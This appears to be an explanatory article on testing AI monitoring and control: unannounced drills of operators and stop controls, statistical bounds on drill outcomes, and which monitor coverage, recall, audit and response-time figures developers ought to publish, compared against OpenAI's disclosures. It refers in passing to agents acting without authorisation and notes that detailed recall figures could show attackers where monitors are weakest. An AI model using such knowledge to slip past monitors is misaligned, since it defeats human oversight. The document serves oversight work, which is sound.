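Diario TI reports that OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, among other methods. These methods all test software. In the September breach, most of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert, so developers also need to test their people and their stop control.

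In an unannounced drill, a tester starts a harmless job that looks dangerous and lets the alert arrive normally. The tester records how long someone takes to acknowledge the alert, what that person decides, and when the job actually stops. Nothing valuable depends on the job, so the person on duty can stop it for real. Some drills should use cases that look suspicious but prove innocent when investigated. Otherwise, someone who stopped every job without reading anything would get a perfect score.

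New York City's health department tested hospitals' responses in this way from December 2015 to May 2016. It sent people pretending to have symptoms of measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory infection, into 49 emergency departments without warning the staff on duty. The department reported in 2017 that staff masked and isolated the patient in 78% of the 95 drills. The median time to a mask was a minute and a half, but the longest was 47 minutes. If a developer published only its median response time, readers would not see its longest delays, which are the most likely to exceed the lead time.

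Unannounced tests can also expose much worse failures than expected. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners, like AI operators, spend nearly all their time on harmless cases, so without tests there is little evidence of how they would handle a dangerous one.

Success in a few drills is weak evidence that a monitoring system works. Even if people intervene in time in all of 20 drills, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%. Daytime drills also reveal little about how the system works at night, so a developer should schedule some drills at night and on weekends and report those results separately.

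An operator who expects drills may assume that a real alert is only a test, so operators should treat every alert as real until the drill is over. The stop control needs separate and more frequent tests, because it can fail after a software change even if the staff do everything right. Engineers can run a small job on each type of system, order it to stop and time how long it keeps getting output from the model.

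### Figures a developer should publish

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six claims for outside evaluators to test. The first three are that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. The proposal deliberately leaves out containment, so a developer would also have to report whether its staff and its stop control work in time.

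The table lists a minimum set of figures and compares it with public information about OpenAI, which has disclosed more than enough to make the comparison useful.

| Figure to publish | What is public about OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Share of activity that monitors really read, for each type of work | Claims of full coverage for several types of work; an outside estimate of 75–94% eligible in July |
| Recall on planted cases, by type, with the number of cases | A perfect score on one sabotage test in March; no detection rates in the October account |
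| Size of the audit of unflagged activity, problems found and upper bound | Audits of internal traffic are among its tests, but the October account gives no detection rates |
| Number of alerts and share that were real | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, many from deliberate tests |
| Median and longest times to alert, acknowledge, decide and stop, in incidents and drills | Times for the September breach; a stated limit of 35 seconds for the stop control |
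| Who checked the figures, and what they could not see or publish | A broad summary of one outside review, with its main restrictions |

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour in the previous six months. The reports help explain how agents go wrong, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how much activity the monitors covered and how much they missed.

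Publishing recall figures for each type of misbehaviour could show attackers where the monitor is weakest. Developers could reasonably give the most detailed figures only to outside reviewers and publish figures for broader groups of misbehaviour, but this risk is not a good reason to withhold coverage, audit sizes or response times.

Publishing only the number of missed problems would also reward developers for auditing fewer sessions. Suppose one developer audits 300,000 unflagged sessions and finds three problems, while another audits 300 and finds none. The second would report fewer missed problems, even though the upper bound on the rate of problems in its unflagged sessions is 1 in 100, compared with about 1 in 39,000 for the first.
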